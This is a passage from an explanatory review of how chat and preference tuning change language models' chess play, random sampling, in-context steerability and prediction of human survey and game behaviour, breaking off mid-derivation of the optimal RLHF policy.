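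The model gets no picture of the board, so it has to work out the position from the list of moves. Nicholas Carlini (2023) points out in *Playing chess with large language models* that even choosing a legal move means considering what the opponent could capture next, because a player may not make a move that leaves their own king in check. Tracking the position seems possible. Carlini mentions research in which a language model trained on moves from Othello, a simpler game, learned to represent the board internally.

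### Acher's 2023 experiment

The debate began in September 2023, when OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. People soon noticed that it could play whole games of chess at a good amateur level, while OpenAI's chat models were known for making illegal moves. One early tester suggested that RLHF had made the chat models worse at chess. To get firmer evidence, Mathieu Acher collected 878 automated games between four OpenAI models and chess engines for *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023).

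Most of the games were against Stockfish, an extremely strong engine that Acher weakened to between 1300 and 2000 on the Elo scale, the standard rating scale in chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them, counting a draw as half a win.

| Model | Games against Stockfish | Games with an illegal move | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 439 | 70 | 16% |
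| GPT-4 | 94 | 30 | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (chat) | 30 | 28 | 93% |

GPT-3.5 Instruct was also a much stronger player than GPT-4, a newer model that was better at most other things. Counting illegal moves as losses, Acher estimated their ratings at 1696 and 1305. With that gap, GPT-3.5 Instruct should score about 90% against GPT-4.

An error rate of 16% still sounds bad for the better model, but most of its 70 "illegal moves" weren't chess moves at all:

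| What GPT-3.5 Instruct wrote | Games |
|---|---|
| "1-0" | 49 |
| "1-" | 4 |
| A pawn promotion without the new piece, such as "gxh8=" | 6 |
| The start of a comment | 5 |
| A move that the position did not allow | 6 |

In PGN, "1-0" means White has won. The model was playing Black in all but one of these games, so writing "1-0" was in effect a resignation. When Acher analyzed 48 of the games with Stockfish, White had a forced checkmate in 19 and a large advantage in 25, and the other four positions were unclear.

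The prompt may also have encouraged this. Both prompts that Acher published give the result as "1-0" in their headers, so a model that continues the text faithfully should end the record with a win for White, even if it is supposed to be playing Black.

Carlini saw other signs that GPT-3.5 Instruct was predicting a game record rather than trying to win. When White brought the king out on the second move, a terrible move that people play as a joke, the model replied with the same move, as human opponents often do. The model was also only about half as good at chess puzzles when Carlini replaced the moves leading to each position with legal but implausible ones. A conventional chess program would use only the current position. Carlini suggested that the model may have taken the strange moves as evidence of weak players, or may have lost track of the pieces.

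GPT-3.5 Instruct made an illegal move in 1.4% of its games, or about one in every 3,800 moves, not counting resignations, comments and unfinished promotions. Carlini saw no invalid moves in at least a few thousand, which fits this rate.

GPT-4 made a different kind of error. One of the 30 was the word "Checkmate!", but nearly all the others were ordinary moves that were illegal in the position. GPT-4 made about one illegal move in every 160, more than 20 times GPT-3.5 Instruct's rate. The headline comparison of 32% with 16% therefore greatly understates the difference.

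Acher's treatment of promotions also favored GPT-4. A program completed GPT-4's promotions with a queen, but not GPT-3.5 Instruct's. This mattered most in games against an opponent that picked legal moves at random, where promotions were common. GPT-3.5 Instruct failed in 16 of 61 such games, 13 times by leaving a promotion unfinished and three times by writing a comment. If Acher had completed its promotions too, and those games had then ended without another failure, its failure rate would have dropped from 26% to 5%. GPT-4 failed in 26 of 85 games against the random opponent. In eight of those failures it wrote only a move number, which is a formatting error, but most of the others were real illegal moves.

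GPT-3.5 Instruct also failed more often at a higher temperature. Acher ran 101 of its games against Stockfish at a temperature of 0.8 and the others at 0. The failure rate, including resignations, was 12% at 0 and more than doubled to 29% at 0.8, though Acher described the increase as slight. The model also played worse at 0.8, by over 200 Elo points, so some of the extra failures may be resignations from worse positions.

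### Why a small error rate ruins so many games

GPT-4's 30 illegal moves were only 0.66% of the 4,527 moves it made against Stockfish. Its games lasted 48 moves on average. If every move has the same independent chance of being illegal, the chance of at least one illegal move in 48 is

$$1-(1-0.0066)^{48}\approx 0.27$$

or 27%. The observed share was 32%. The formula comes out too low because illegal moves cut about a third of the games short, which pulled down the average length. If all the games would otherwise have lasted 58 moves, the same error rate would produce the observed 32%.

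GPT-3.5 Turbo's 28 failures in 30 games could likewise result from a low error rate per move. If 6.5% of its moves were illegal, it would fail in about 93% of 40-move games.

GPT-3.5 Instruct's rate of illegal moves, including resignations and formatting errors, was 0.3% per move. Another tester got the same result from 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, in which 99.7% of the model's 8,000 moves were legal. The measurement seems solid, but the cause of the difference between the models is much less clear.

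### Did chat training do the harm?

Acher concluded that the results were the first solid evidence that training a GPT model for chat makes it worse at a well-defined problem. He also mentioned other possible explanations, including different training data and a poor choice of prompt, both of which are serious problems for his conclusion.

Carlini describes GPT-3.5 Instruct as instruction-tuned, though people often treated it as a base model because it completes text and has no chat format. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) also notes that OpenAI called it an "InstructGPT 3.5 class model". The original InstructGPT models went through SFT and RLHF. If GPT-3.5 Instruct did too, then the best chess player in the experiment had been through preference tuning, which counts against the idea that RLHF inevitably ruins a model's chess play.

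Acher's fourth model, text-davinci-003, was an older OpenAI model that had been through RLHF but, like GPT-3.5 Instruct, completed plain text. It made an illegal move in 72 of its 73 games, and the games lasted only 12 moves on average. So completing plain text didn't guarantee legal play either. The two tuned completion models ended up at opposite extremes, presumably because their training differed in some other way, such as how much chess it included.

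Nobody outside OpenAI knew which base models these systems were built on or what chess data they had been trained on. A few months later, OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reported that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, but only games between players rated 1800 or higher. GPT-4 had therefore seen good chess in the same format that worked well for GPT-3.5 Instruct. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that GPT-4 had never learned from game records, but GPT-3.5 Instruct could still have seen far more games or a wider range of them.

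The prompts also differed. GPT-3.5 Instruct received a single PGN record to continue, while the chat models received an instruction to play as a grandmaster, followed by the moves as separate messages. Acher did this because the chat models tended to explain the game instead of playing a move when he gave them a PGN record. The comparison therefore changed both the model and the prompt format.

A different prompt could make a chat model break the rules much less often. One person played 19 games on Chess.com with the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, pasting in the full list of moves each time and asking only for the next one. Almost all the games were free of illegal moves, and the model reached a rating of 1402. The tester treated the occasional illegal move as a resignation. Nineteen games are too few for a precise error rate, but the rate was far below 28 failures in 30. *Chess as a case study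 in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* also reported that ChatGPT could play at around 1000 Elo with a suitable prompt.

### Dynomight's tests

If chat tuning makes models worse at chess, base models should play better than their own chat versions. In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight tested this in a comparison of 13 language models, all playing against Stockfish on its lowest setting. GPT-3.5 Instruct again did far better than any other model. However, *Rauno's Shortform* reports that there was no gap close to this size between base and chat models in other families.

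This is only weak evidence that tuning is harmless. Most of the models played terribly, and a base model that can barely play has little skill for tuning to damage. A reader also objected that Dynomight gave the base models an instruction-style prompt, which suits chat models better than a plain game record would. The results were also sensitive to small details, since the open models played much worse when the prompt ended in a space. This was probably because a language model's tokens usually include the space before a word.

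The tests also can't show how often the models broke the rules, because Dynomight enforced legal play. The open models could choose only from legal moves. OpenAI's models got up to ten attempts at each move, and if all ten failed, a program picked a legal move at random. The scores therefore measure playing strength, although an OpenAI model that needed many random moves would have played worse.

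Dynomight considered four possible explanations for GPT-3.5 Instruct's success at chess: instruction tuning may destroy an ability that large base models have, this model may have been trained on more chess games, its architecture may differ from that of other models, or different kinds of training data may compete with each other.

A second round of tests made it much less likely that chat tuning destroys a model's ability to play chess. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) describes how Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as GPT-3.5 Instruct. The two prompt changes that helped most were adding three examples of a game record with a valid next move and having GPT-4o repeat all the moves so far before adding its own. Repeating the moves puts an ordinary game record directly before the next move, much as in the model's training text.

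Three examples in a prompt couldn't teach a model to play chess, so GPT-4o must already have had most of the ability, which the usual chat prompt failed to bring out. According to Best of AI's 2024 summary, Dynomight theorized that OpenAI trains its base models on more or better chess games than other developers do, and that those base models would play very well if outsiders could use them to complete a PGN record. That would explain both the open models' poor results and GPT-4o's recovery. Outsiders can't test the theory because they don't have access to OpenAI's base models.

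None of the fixes brought a chat model quite up to the level of GPT-3.5 Instruct. An ability that a model shows only with a carefully designed prompt is also of little use to someone who just asks for a game of chess.

### One block of moves or alternating messages?

In early 2024, a group of researchers separated the effect of the prompt format from the effect of the model more directly. They took positions from chess games and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for the next move. Some prompts gave the game so far in a single message. Others split it into alternating messages, with the user's moves in the user's turns and the model's moves in its own.

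The share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to a little over 25% among the prompts that almost always produced a readable chess move. The effects of minor changes in wording were hard to predict. Telling the model that it was playing Black changed the results a lot, and adding examples of the output format, such as "Bb3", made them worse.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to choose good moves, separately for each prompt. Among the models that received the game in one block, the earlier differences between prompts largely disappeared. The models that received alternating messages still made more illegal moves, even though they were fine-tuned on the same chess data.

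The format matters, and GPT-4's games in Acher's experiment used the less suitable one, with each move in a separate message. GPT-4 might well have made fewer illegal moves with the whole game in one block.

But format is unlikely to explain everything. In the same study, GPT-3.5 Instruct made illegal moves only 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black, while GPT-3.5 Turbo made them at least 20 times as often, even with its best prompt. None of the fine-tuned chat models matched GPT-3.5 Instruct. A model with a 5% chance of an illegal move each turn would get through a 40-move game without one only 13% of the time, which is in line with GPT-3.5 Turbo's poor results against Stockfish. The remaining gap could come from chat training, the markers that surround every message in a chat, or a difference between the two base models.

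The chat model's legal moves, however, were about as good as those of GPT-3.5 Instruct. With the best prompts, the researchers could not confidently tell the two models apart by how much worse their moves were than Stockfish's. This comparison somewhat favors the chat model, because the average excludes positions where it made an illegal move, and those may well have been harder. But it suggests that the chat model was fairly good at recognizing good moves but much less reliable at following the rules.

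A limited amount of fine-tuning didn't close the gap between the formats. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably adjusts only a small number of added parameters, and that more data or full fine-tuning might have closed it.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these experiments followed one model from its base version through SFT and preference tuning while measuring its illegal moves.

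*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) is partly suited to this question because it follows chess models across stages of training. Pretraining uses 54 billion tokens of games played on the website Lichess in 2022, balanced to cover players rated from 800 to 3000. Post-training uses 156,000 chess puzzles. Because puzzles have correct solutions, this post-training resembles training on checkable tasks, and it cannot show how training a model to give answers that people like affects its chess.

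A direct test would first train an open base model on game records until it almost always plays legally, because a weak starting point could hide any damage from chat tuning, as it may have done in Dynomight's comparison. The model would then go through SFT and DPO on ordinary chat data with no chess in it. At each stage, researchers would give it the same unfinished PGN records and add up the probability it assigns to all the legal moves. This would avoid problems with unreadable answers and detect a shift towards illegal moves even if the model's top choice stayed legal. Repeating the test with the game inside a chat message would measure the effect of the format.

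### Newer models

Chat models differ widely in how often they break the rules. In spring 2024, a public benchmark tested ten of them on the same 1,000 chess puzzles. GPT-4o proposed an illegal move in 12.7% of the puzzles, GPT-4 in 18.3%, Claude 3 Opus in 46.4%, GPT-3.5 Turbo in 68.3% and the open model Mixtral 8x7B in 83.2%. All of them were chat-tuned, so chat tuning can't explain the spread. Differences in size and in the amount of chess in the training data are more plausible causes. An eleventh model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got no score because it wouldn't reply with just a move, whatever the prompt. This was a failure to follow instructions and doesn't show whether the model knew the rules.

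The largest comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models comes from Kolasani and colleagues, whose benchmark lets a model request the board and a list of legal moves. Each model played 30 games as Black against an opponent that moved at random. These are the outcomes as percentages of games:

| Model | Failed to follow the procedure | Lost by checkmate | Drew | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 reasoning models | 24.4 | 0.0 | 30.2 | 45.4 |
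| Average of 29 other models | 71.9 | 2.8 | 24.6 | 0.7 |
| o3 (medium effort) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 6.7 | 90.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 90.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 0.0 |

Reasoning models failed about a third as often as the others. They get extra training for reasoning on top of the usual tuning, so more post-training doesn't have to mean more rule-breaking. However, the averages compare different models, not the same models before and after that training. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, still failed in 60% of its games.

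GPT-4o never failed to follow the procedure, and its games lasted almost to the limit of 100 moves per side, but it won only one game in 30 against an opponent with no skill. A model can follow the rules almost perfectly and still be very bad at winning, at least when it can look up the legal moves.

Besides illegal moves, the failures in the table include invalid requests and games in which the model used up ten rounds of conversation without moving. When Kolasani and colleagues put the board and the legal moves directly into the prompt, so that the model only had to choose a move, the score (which counts a draw as half a win) rose from 73% to 97% for OpenAI's o4-mini and from 62% to 72% for Grok 3 Mini. At least for o4-mini, much of the difficulty came from the procedure rather than from chess itself.

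Taking away the option to look up legal moves had mixed effects. Grok 3 Mini's score fell to 37%, which suggests the model depended on the list. o4-mini's score rose to 87%. With only 30 games in each setting, a change of that size could be partly due to chance.

The benchmark also normally gives the model the current position without the earlier moves. This is fair to a model that analyzes the board, but it removes the game record that GPT-3.5 Instruct relied on. Adding those moves raised Grok 3 Mini's score to 75% and hardly changed o4-mini's.

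Formatting errors have become rare in most recent models, but not all. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports how often six model configurations gave an answer that was not a readable chess move. The rate was 0.07% for GPT-4o, 0.20% for GPT-3.5, 0.47% for Gemini and 14.4% for Claude Opus. For GPT-5, it was 0.67% with minimal reasoning and 0.07% with moderate reasoning. The study counts unreadable answers as illegal moves, so Claude Opus's rate of illegal moves is at least 14.4% even if it never misunderstood the position. Ranking models by that rate may make Claude Opus look far worse at the rules than it is.

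Reasoning hasn't eliminated real illegal moves. In *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess*, Acher found a four-move sequence after which both versions of GPT-5 played an illegal move. He had found similar failures in o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Because he was looking for a position that would cause an error, the example doesn't show how common such errors are. By contrast, o3 had a perfect record against the random opponent, but there it could ask for the legal moves.

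ChessBench, a public ranking of language models by their chess, includes models from 2026. In July, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with a rating of 1149, followed by GPT-5.5 at 1119 and Gemini 3.6 Flash at 1100. In *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (2026), a blogger named Jonathan attributes the low ratings mainly to models losing track of the board and making illegal moves. This argument appears in a summary that Claude wrote. Ratings alone can't confirm it, because a model can also lose by playing legal but bad moves.

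These ratings can't be compared directly with the 1750 or so that Acher estimated for GPT-3.5 Instruct in 2023, so they don't show that three years of post-training have made language models worse at chess. Acher's rating depends on estimates of how strong a weakened Stockfish is, ChessBench has its own scale, and the two used different procedures. Kolasani and colleagues used yet another scale, on which o3, the strongest model they rated, scored only 758. To find out whether the newest models break the rules more or less often than GPT-3.5 Instruct did, someone would have to give them all the same unfinished games and report illegal moves separately from unreadable answers.

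## Can a tuned model still follow a distribution or a new rule given in the prompt?

Tuned models often follow a distribution or new rule in the prompt less well than their base models do, but a lot depends on how the user asks. Most do badly when each reply should be a random draw, even if the prompt states the exact probabilities. Tuning also tends to make models worse at picking up an unfamiliar pattern from examples. But tuned models can accurately describe distributions that they fail to sample from, and they give more usable answers than base models when the prompt contains no examples.

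The evidence here is better than for chess. Most of these experiments compare a base model with tuned versions of it, and two follow a model through successive training stages.

### Picking a random number

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked the Llama 3.1 base model and four tuned versions, each in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter sizes, for a random whole number from 0 to 10. Three of the tuned versions come from successive stages of the Allen Institute's Tulu 3 recipe (SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning). The fourth is Meta's own Llama Instruct.

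Each model gave 1,500 valid answers, so a uniform source would have produced each number about 136 times. The base models came fairly close, with a slight preference for 7. The tuned models strongly preferred 7, as people do when asked for a random number, and Llama Instruct chose it most of the time. Measured by chi-squared, the tuned models were roughly ten or more times as far from uniform as the base models. The SFT version of Tulu was the least affected. Every 70-billion-parameter model was further from uniform than its smaller counterpart.

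Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem either. West and Potts raised it for the smaller tuned models until their next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's, but the tuned models' answers were still less uniform. Much of the added randomness seems to have gone to tokens that weren't valid answers.

When the models had to give ten numbers at once, the total counts of each number became much more even. Three of the four tuned 70-billion-parameter models came closer to uniform than the base model. But the tuned models achieved this partly by avoiding repeats. In ten random draws from 11 numbers, three repeats is the most common outcome, and a sequence without any repeats turns up only about once in 650 tries. Three was also the most common number of repeats for both base models, while for every tuned model it was zero.

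### Why predictable players lose

In some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, a predictable player loses on average to an opponent who knows their habits. If someone plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of rounds, ties 25% and loses 25%. If the player chooses rock 90% of the time and the others 5% each, the same opponent wins 90% and loses only 5%. The only strategy that no opponent can exploit is to play each move with a probability of one third.

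West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that read the model's probabilities for its next move and countered the most likely one. In hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place and the program searched the most likely one. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A perfectly random player would average 0 in rock-paper-scissors and 71.4 in hide-and-seek.

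| Llama 3.1 version | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu after reinforcement learning | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model had the best score in every column, though it fell well short of random play. In rock-paper-scissors, it usually gave its most likely move a probability of about 50%. The tuned models were sometimes far more predictable, and in some rounds the larger Llama Instruct gave one move a probability close to 100%. The tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

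The Tulu rows help separate the effects of the training stages. DPO lowered the score in all four columns, which is good evidence that preference tuning does harm beyond that of SFT. But SFT lowered the hide-and-seek score more than DPO did, and the final stage changed little.

Real opponents can't read a model's probabilities, so these scores show how exploitable a model is in the worst case. A model that can run code could also avoid the problem by using a random number generator.

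### Originality and benchmark scores

West and Potts also tested creative writing, on a much smaller scale. Llama Instruct, the final version of Tulu and the 70-billion-parameter base model wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. In separate tasks, people compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness and overall preference.

On all four topics, the base model wrote the most original poem and a tuned model wrote the most pleasant one. Tuned models also wrote the preferred poem on three of the topics. Preference correlated modestly with pleasantness (0.34) and almost not at all with originality (−0.08). If the people who rate answers for preference tuning have similar tastes, their ratings would do little to encourage originality.

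The tuned models' poems could be very repetitive. Three of one tuned model's five coffee poems opened with "Rich aroma fills the air", the other two shared a different first line, and all five of its poems about sleep began with "Softly". This repetition may have helped the base model by making its poems stand out. The result is suggestive at best, because there were only 15 poems per topic.

The Llama models that scored higher on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of benchmarks, tended to do worse on random numbers and games. West and Potts suggest there may be a fundamental trade-off between the two. But there were only five versions of each size, and tuning raises benchmark scores, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between base and tuned models. It doesn't show that a model must become more predictable to do well on benchmarks.

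### Describing a distribution without being able to sample from it

A tuned model can fail to follow a distribution even when the prompt states the probabilities. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B all 200 times. The model evidently used the stated probabilities to pick the likelier answer rather than to sample.

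GPT-4o matched a target distribution far better when asked for the whole distribution at once. Over five target distributions, the average total variation distance was 0.52 when it gave one answer per call, but 0.03 when it either listed 20 draws in one reply or stated the probabilities. The lists weren't really random, because separate lists came out in nearly the same order. GPT-4o seems to have worked out how many of each answer it needed and then arranged them. For a user who needs random draws, the best approach is to ask for the probabilities and sample from them with an ordinary program.

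Jang and colleagues also compared three base models with their tuned versions on single draws. These are the average distances from the target:

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were not reliable either, and all three did badly on the two uneven distributions with five options. The 70/30 target was an exception to the general pattern, because the tuned Llama came closer to it than its base model did (0.02 versus 0.15).

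The base models had three worked examples in their prompts and the tuned models had none, which could have affected the comparison. To check, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and varied how much of the difference between the base and tuned models' parameters they applied. Qwen's distance from the target was 0.20 with none of the change, 0.29 with half and 0.46 with all of it. Most of the effect therefore comes from the change in parameters, although the chat prompt may account for the remaining increase to 0.54.

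Preference tuning is not the only cause. According to public descriptions, the tuned Mistral model went through SFT without RLHF, and it still got much worse. For OLMo 2 7B, the distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. SFT and DPO each account for a little over 40% of the total rise. But each stage built on the one before, so these figures can't show what DPO alone would do to a base model.

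Further training alone doesn't seem to cause the problem. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was pretrained on trillions of additional tokens, was about as close to the targets as the original base model (0.17 against 0.20).

More recent tuned models differ widely. When Jang and colleagues asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 all 200 times and Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91% of calls. GPT-5.4 came much closer to uniform. Its most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of its answers, and it gave 59 different numbers, compared with about 87 expected from a uniform source. These models have no public base versions for comparison.

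### Learning a new pattern from examples

A prompt can also set a distribution through examples. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from capability elicitation, the more familiar use of examples to draw out a skill the model already has. For instance, three English sentences with their French translations mainly prompt a model to translate. Ten film ratings from one person, however, give the model information it couldn't have had before. It has to start with a range of possible tastes and adjust its probabilities as the ratings come in. The paper calls this ability in-context steerability.

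The number game, a task from cognitive science, illustrates this adjustment. People see a few numbers that fit a hidden rule and judge whether another number fits. Suppose the numbers go up to 100 and the rule is either "even numbers" or "powers of two" from 2 to 64. There are 50 even numbers but only six powers of two. If the first example is 16, it was about eight times as likely to be drawn at random under "powers of two" as under "even numbers". After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is almost 5,000 to 1. A good reasoner should therefore go from unsure to confident within a few examples.

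The language model is given some of one person's judgments and has to predict that person's next one, including any mistakes. This is one of more than 90 tasks in Spectrum Suite, which Sorensen and colleagues assembled from over 40 sources. Another uses the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. The model is given up to 21 of a person's answers and predicts that person's answer to another question.

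| Task and model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Log loss, base | Log loss, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number game, Gemma 3 12B | 64.3% | 65.6% | 0.71 | 1.80 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Number game, Qwen3 14B | 69.8% | 71.0% | 0.70 | 1.28 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Number game, Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 67.5% | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Values survey, Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 1.50 | 4.10 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
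| Values survey, Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 1.74 | 4.35 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Values survey, Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 1.57 | 1.76 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In the number game, the tuned models were slightly more accurate than the base models, but Gemma's and Qwen's probabilities got much worse. The tuned Gemma's log loss was far above 0.69, the score a model would get by giving "yes" and "no" 50% each every time. The base models did only about as well as that, perhaps because they gave some probability to text that wasn't a valid answer.

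On the values survey, accuracy fell for all three models, but by no more than 2.2 percentage points. The probabilities again changed more. The typical probability (geometric mean) that Gemma gave to the person's actual answer fell from 22% to less than 2%.

Across the tasks with a fixed set of answers, the tuned models were significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly more accurate in 7. Most of the others showed no clear difference. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot replies a person would prefer, which is close to what preference tuning trains for. Log loss worsened more consistently than accuracy did. It was worse in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen, and for Llama it was worse in 11 and better in 3.

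Sorensen and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU and a test of common sense. This time, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in only 2. Tuning therefore mainly hurt performance on tasks where the examples should have changed the model's expectations, rather than the models' general ability to use examples.

The comparison favored the tuned models, because the researchers tried three prompt formats with each one, including the base model's, and reported the best result. But the results cover only models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and they don't separate the effects of the several training stages behind each tuned model. Llama's smaller losses suggest that the size of the effect depends on how the model was trained.

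### Valid answers and varied answers

Some requests have many good answers, such as naming a car brand, a prime number or a chemical element. Sorensen and colleagues wrote 22 requests of this kind whose answers a program could check, and sampled 100 replies to each. They counted the valid replies and the number of different answers among them, and called the second count the yield. A model that gives 90 valid replies but only nine different answers has a yield of 9, while one that gives 50 valid replies with 40 different answers has a yield of 40.

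These are the average yields for the same three pairs of models:

| Prompt | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 6 | 12 |
| Three examples only | 37 | 22 |
| Description and three examples | 44 | 21 |

When the prompt contained only a description, fewer than 20% of the base models' replies were valid, compared with over 70% of the tuned models' replies. The tuned models repeated themselves a lot but still produced roughly twice as many different valid answers. Adding three examples showed the base models what a valid answer looked like, and they then produced about twice as many different valid answers as the tuned models.

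So a tuned model is better for someone who just types a request. A base model is better for generating many varied answers, if the user can provide a few examples and filter out the bad ones. The same researchers developed a training method that combined high validity with more variety.

### Matching what people say in surveys

Social scientists have begun to use language models as stand-ins for survey participants. A model used this way has to reproduce the disagreement among people. If 60% of people support a policy, a model that always gives the majority's answer is wrong about the other 40%.

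Sorensen and colleagues compared the probabilities from the same three pairs of models with seven sets of target distributions, most of them based on people's answers. The tuned model was further from the target in 20 of 21 comparisons. On survey questions asked in different countries, for example, Gemma's divergence rose from 0.09 to 0.27 after tuning, where 0 is a perfect match. The one exception was Llama on a task about random draws from an urn. However, these scores are based only on the probability that each model gave to valid answers. The base models gave valid answers only about half of their total probability, so they would be less useful in practice than they appear from these scores.

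The ranking can reverse when tuned models write out the distribution. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers, covering moral dilemmas, economic choices and opinion surveys. They read the base models' token probabilities but asked the tuned models for percentages. A score of 100 means a perfect match with people's answers, and 0 means no better than giving every option the same probability.

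By this measure, the tuned Qwen2.5 72B scored 27.6 and its base model 13.3. Small tuned models did badly. OLMo 2 7B Instruct, for example, scored −21.4, which is worse than its base model and much worse than a uniform guess. The best model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored only 40.8.

Hu and colleagues also found that instruction tuning helped on questions where most people agreed and hurt on questions where they were divided. They attribute this to two opposing effects, better instruction-following and a loss of variety. The overall scores therefore depend on how many divisive questions the benchmark contains and on the different methods used to read predictions from the two kinds of model.

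Asking for percentages also worked better than simulating individuals when Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. When the model answered each question as 100 imaginary people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party, the combined answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the real ones. When it directly estimated how the public would answer, the distance was 0.22.

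The main reason seems to be a lack of variation. GPT-4o answered 100 combinations of a person and a question 50 times each, and for 57 of them it gave the same answer every time. Real people who share those six characteristics often disagree with each other, even though any one of them might be just as consistent. The test did not include a base model, so it is evidence of a problem with a tuned model but not of what caused it.

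### Predicting people's choices in games

In the largest comparison of base and tuned models in this area, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested 120 pairs of models on strategy games. They used 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and two repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. For each decision, they gave a model the rules and the game so far, then recorded the probability it assigned to each choice.

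The base model's probabilities correlated more closely with people's choices in 213 comparisons, and the tuned model's did in 22. Base models still had the higher correlation about five times as often as tuned models when both models in a pair received plain text, and also when both received the chat template, so the prompt format doesn't explain their advantage.

The tuned models did better when there was no history to consider:

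| Decisions | Base model better | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Games played only once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models predict how people ought to behave rather than how they do. In one-off games, people's choices are fairly close to the standard game-theory solution, and the tuned models' predictions were closer to it than the base models' were. Over several rounds, people retaliate, return favors and build reputations, which the single-round solution doesn't capture.

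The results also fit a loss of in-context steerability. In the first round, the prompt contains no information about the player. In later rounds, it includes a record of how that person has played, which a model must use to predict well. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, and both could be right.

The count of 213 to 22 overstates the independent evidence, because many of the models are closely related and all of them predicted the same decisions. The researchers also excluded about half of possible comparisons, either because a model gave too little probability to valid choices or because neither model predicted people's choices well. A correlation can also be high even if all of a model's probabilities are too extreme, so the result reflects how well models distinguish likely choices from unlikely ones more than how well calibrated they are. Still, the base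 models' advantage appeared in all four types of game, and the later study by Binz and colleagues found a smaller advantage across a much wider range of psychology experiments.

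## Why does training on human preferences cause these changes?

Preference tuning rewards a model for giving answers people like, not for assigning accurate probabilities. The simplest way for the model to increase its reward is to give the best-liked answer more often. A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this shift, but at the strengths developers usually choose, the tuned model still gives the best-liked answer almost every time, even when that answer's reward is only modestly higher than the others'.

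The mathematics behind this is sound, but it is less clear how much of the measured damage it explains, because real training may not reach the ideal solution and SFT causes some of the same effects without any reward.

### The ideal result of RLHF

Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, and the reference model outputs "coffee" 60% of the time and "tea" 40%. The reward model gives coffee 1 point and tea 0, and the penalty strength *β* is 0.5. Always outputting "coffee" would get a reward of 1 minus a KL penalty of 0.5 × ln(1/0.6), or 0.26, for a score of 0.74. Staying at 60% avoids the penalty and scores 0.60. The highest score, 0.79, comes from outputting "coffee" 92% of the time.

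For any number of answers and any rewards, the best distribution for a prompt is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this formula for *r(y)* and put the result into the RLHF objective, which then becomes

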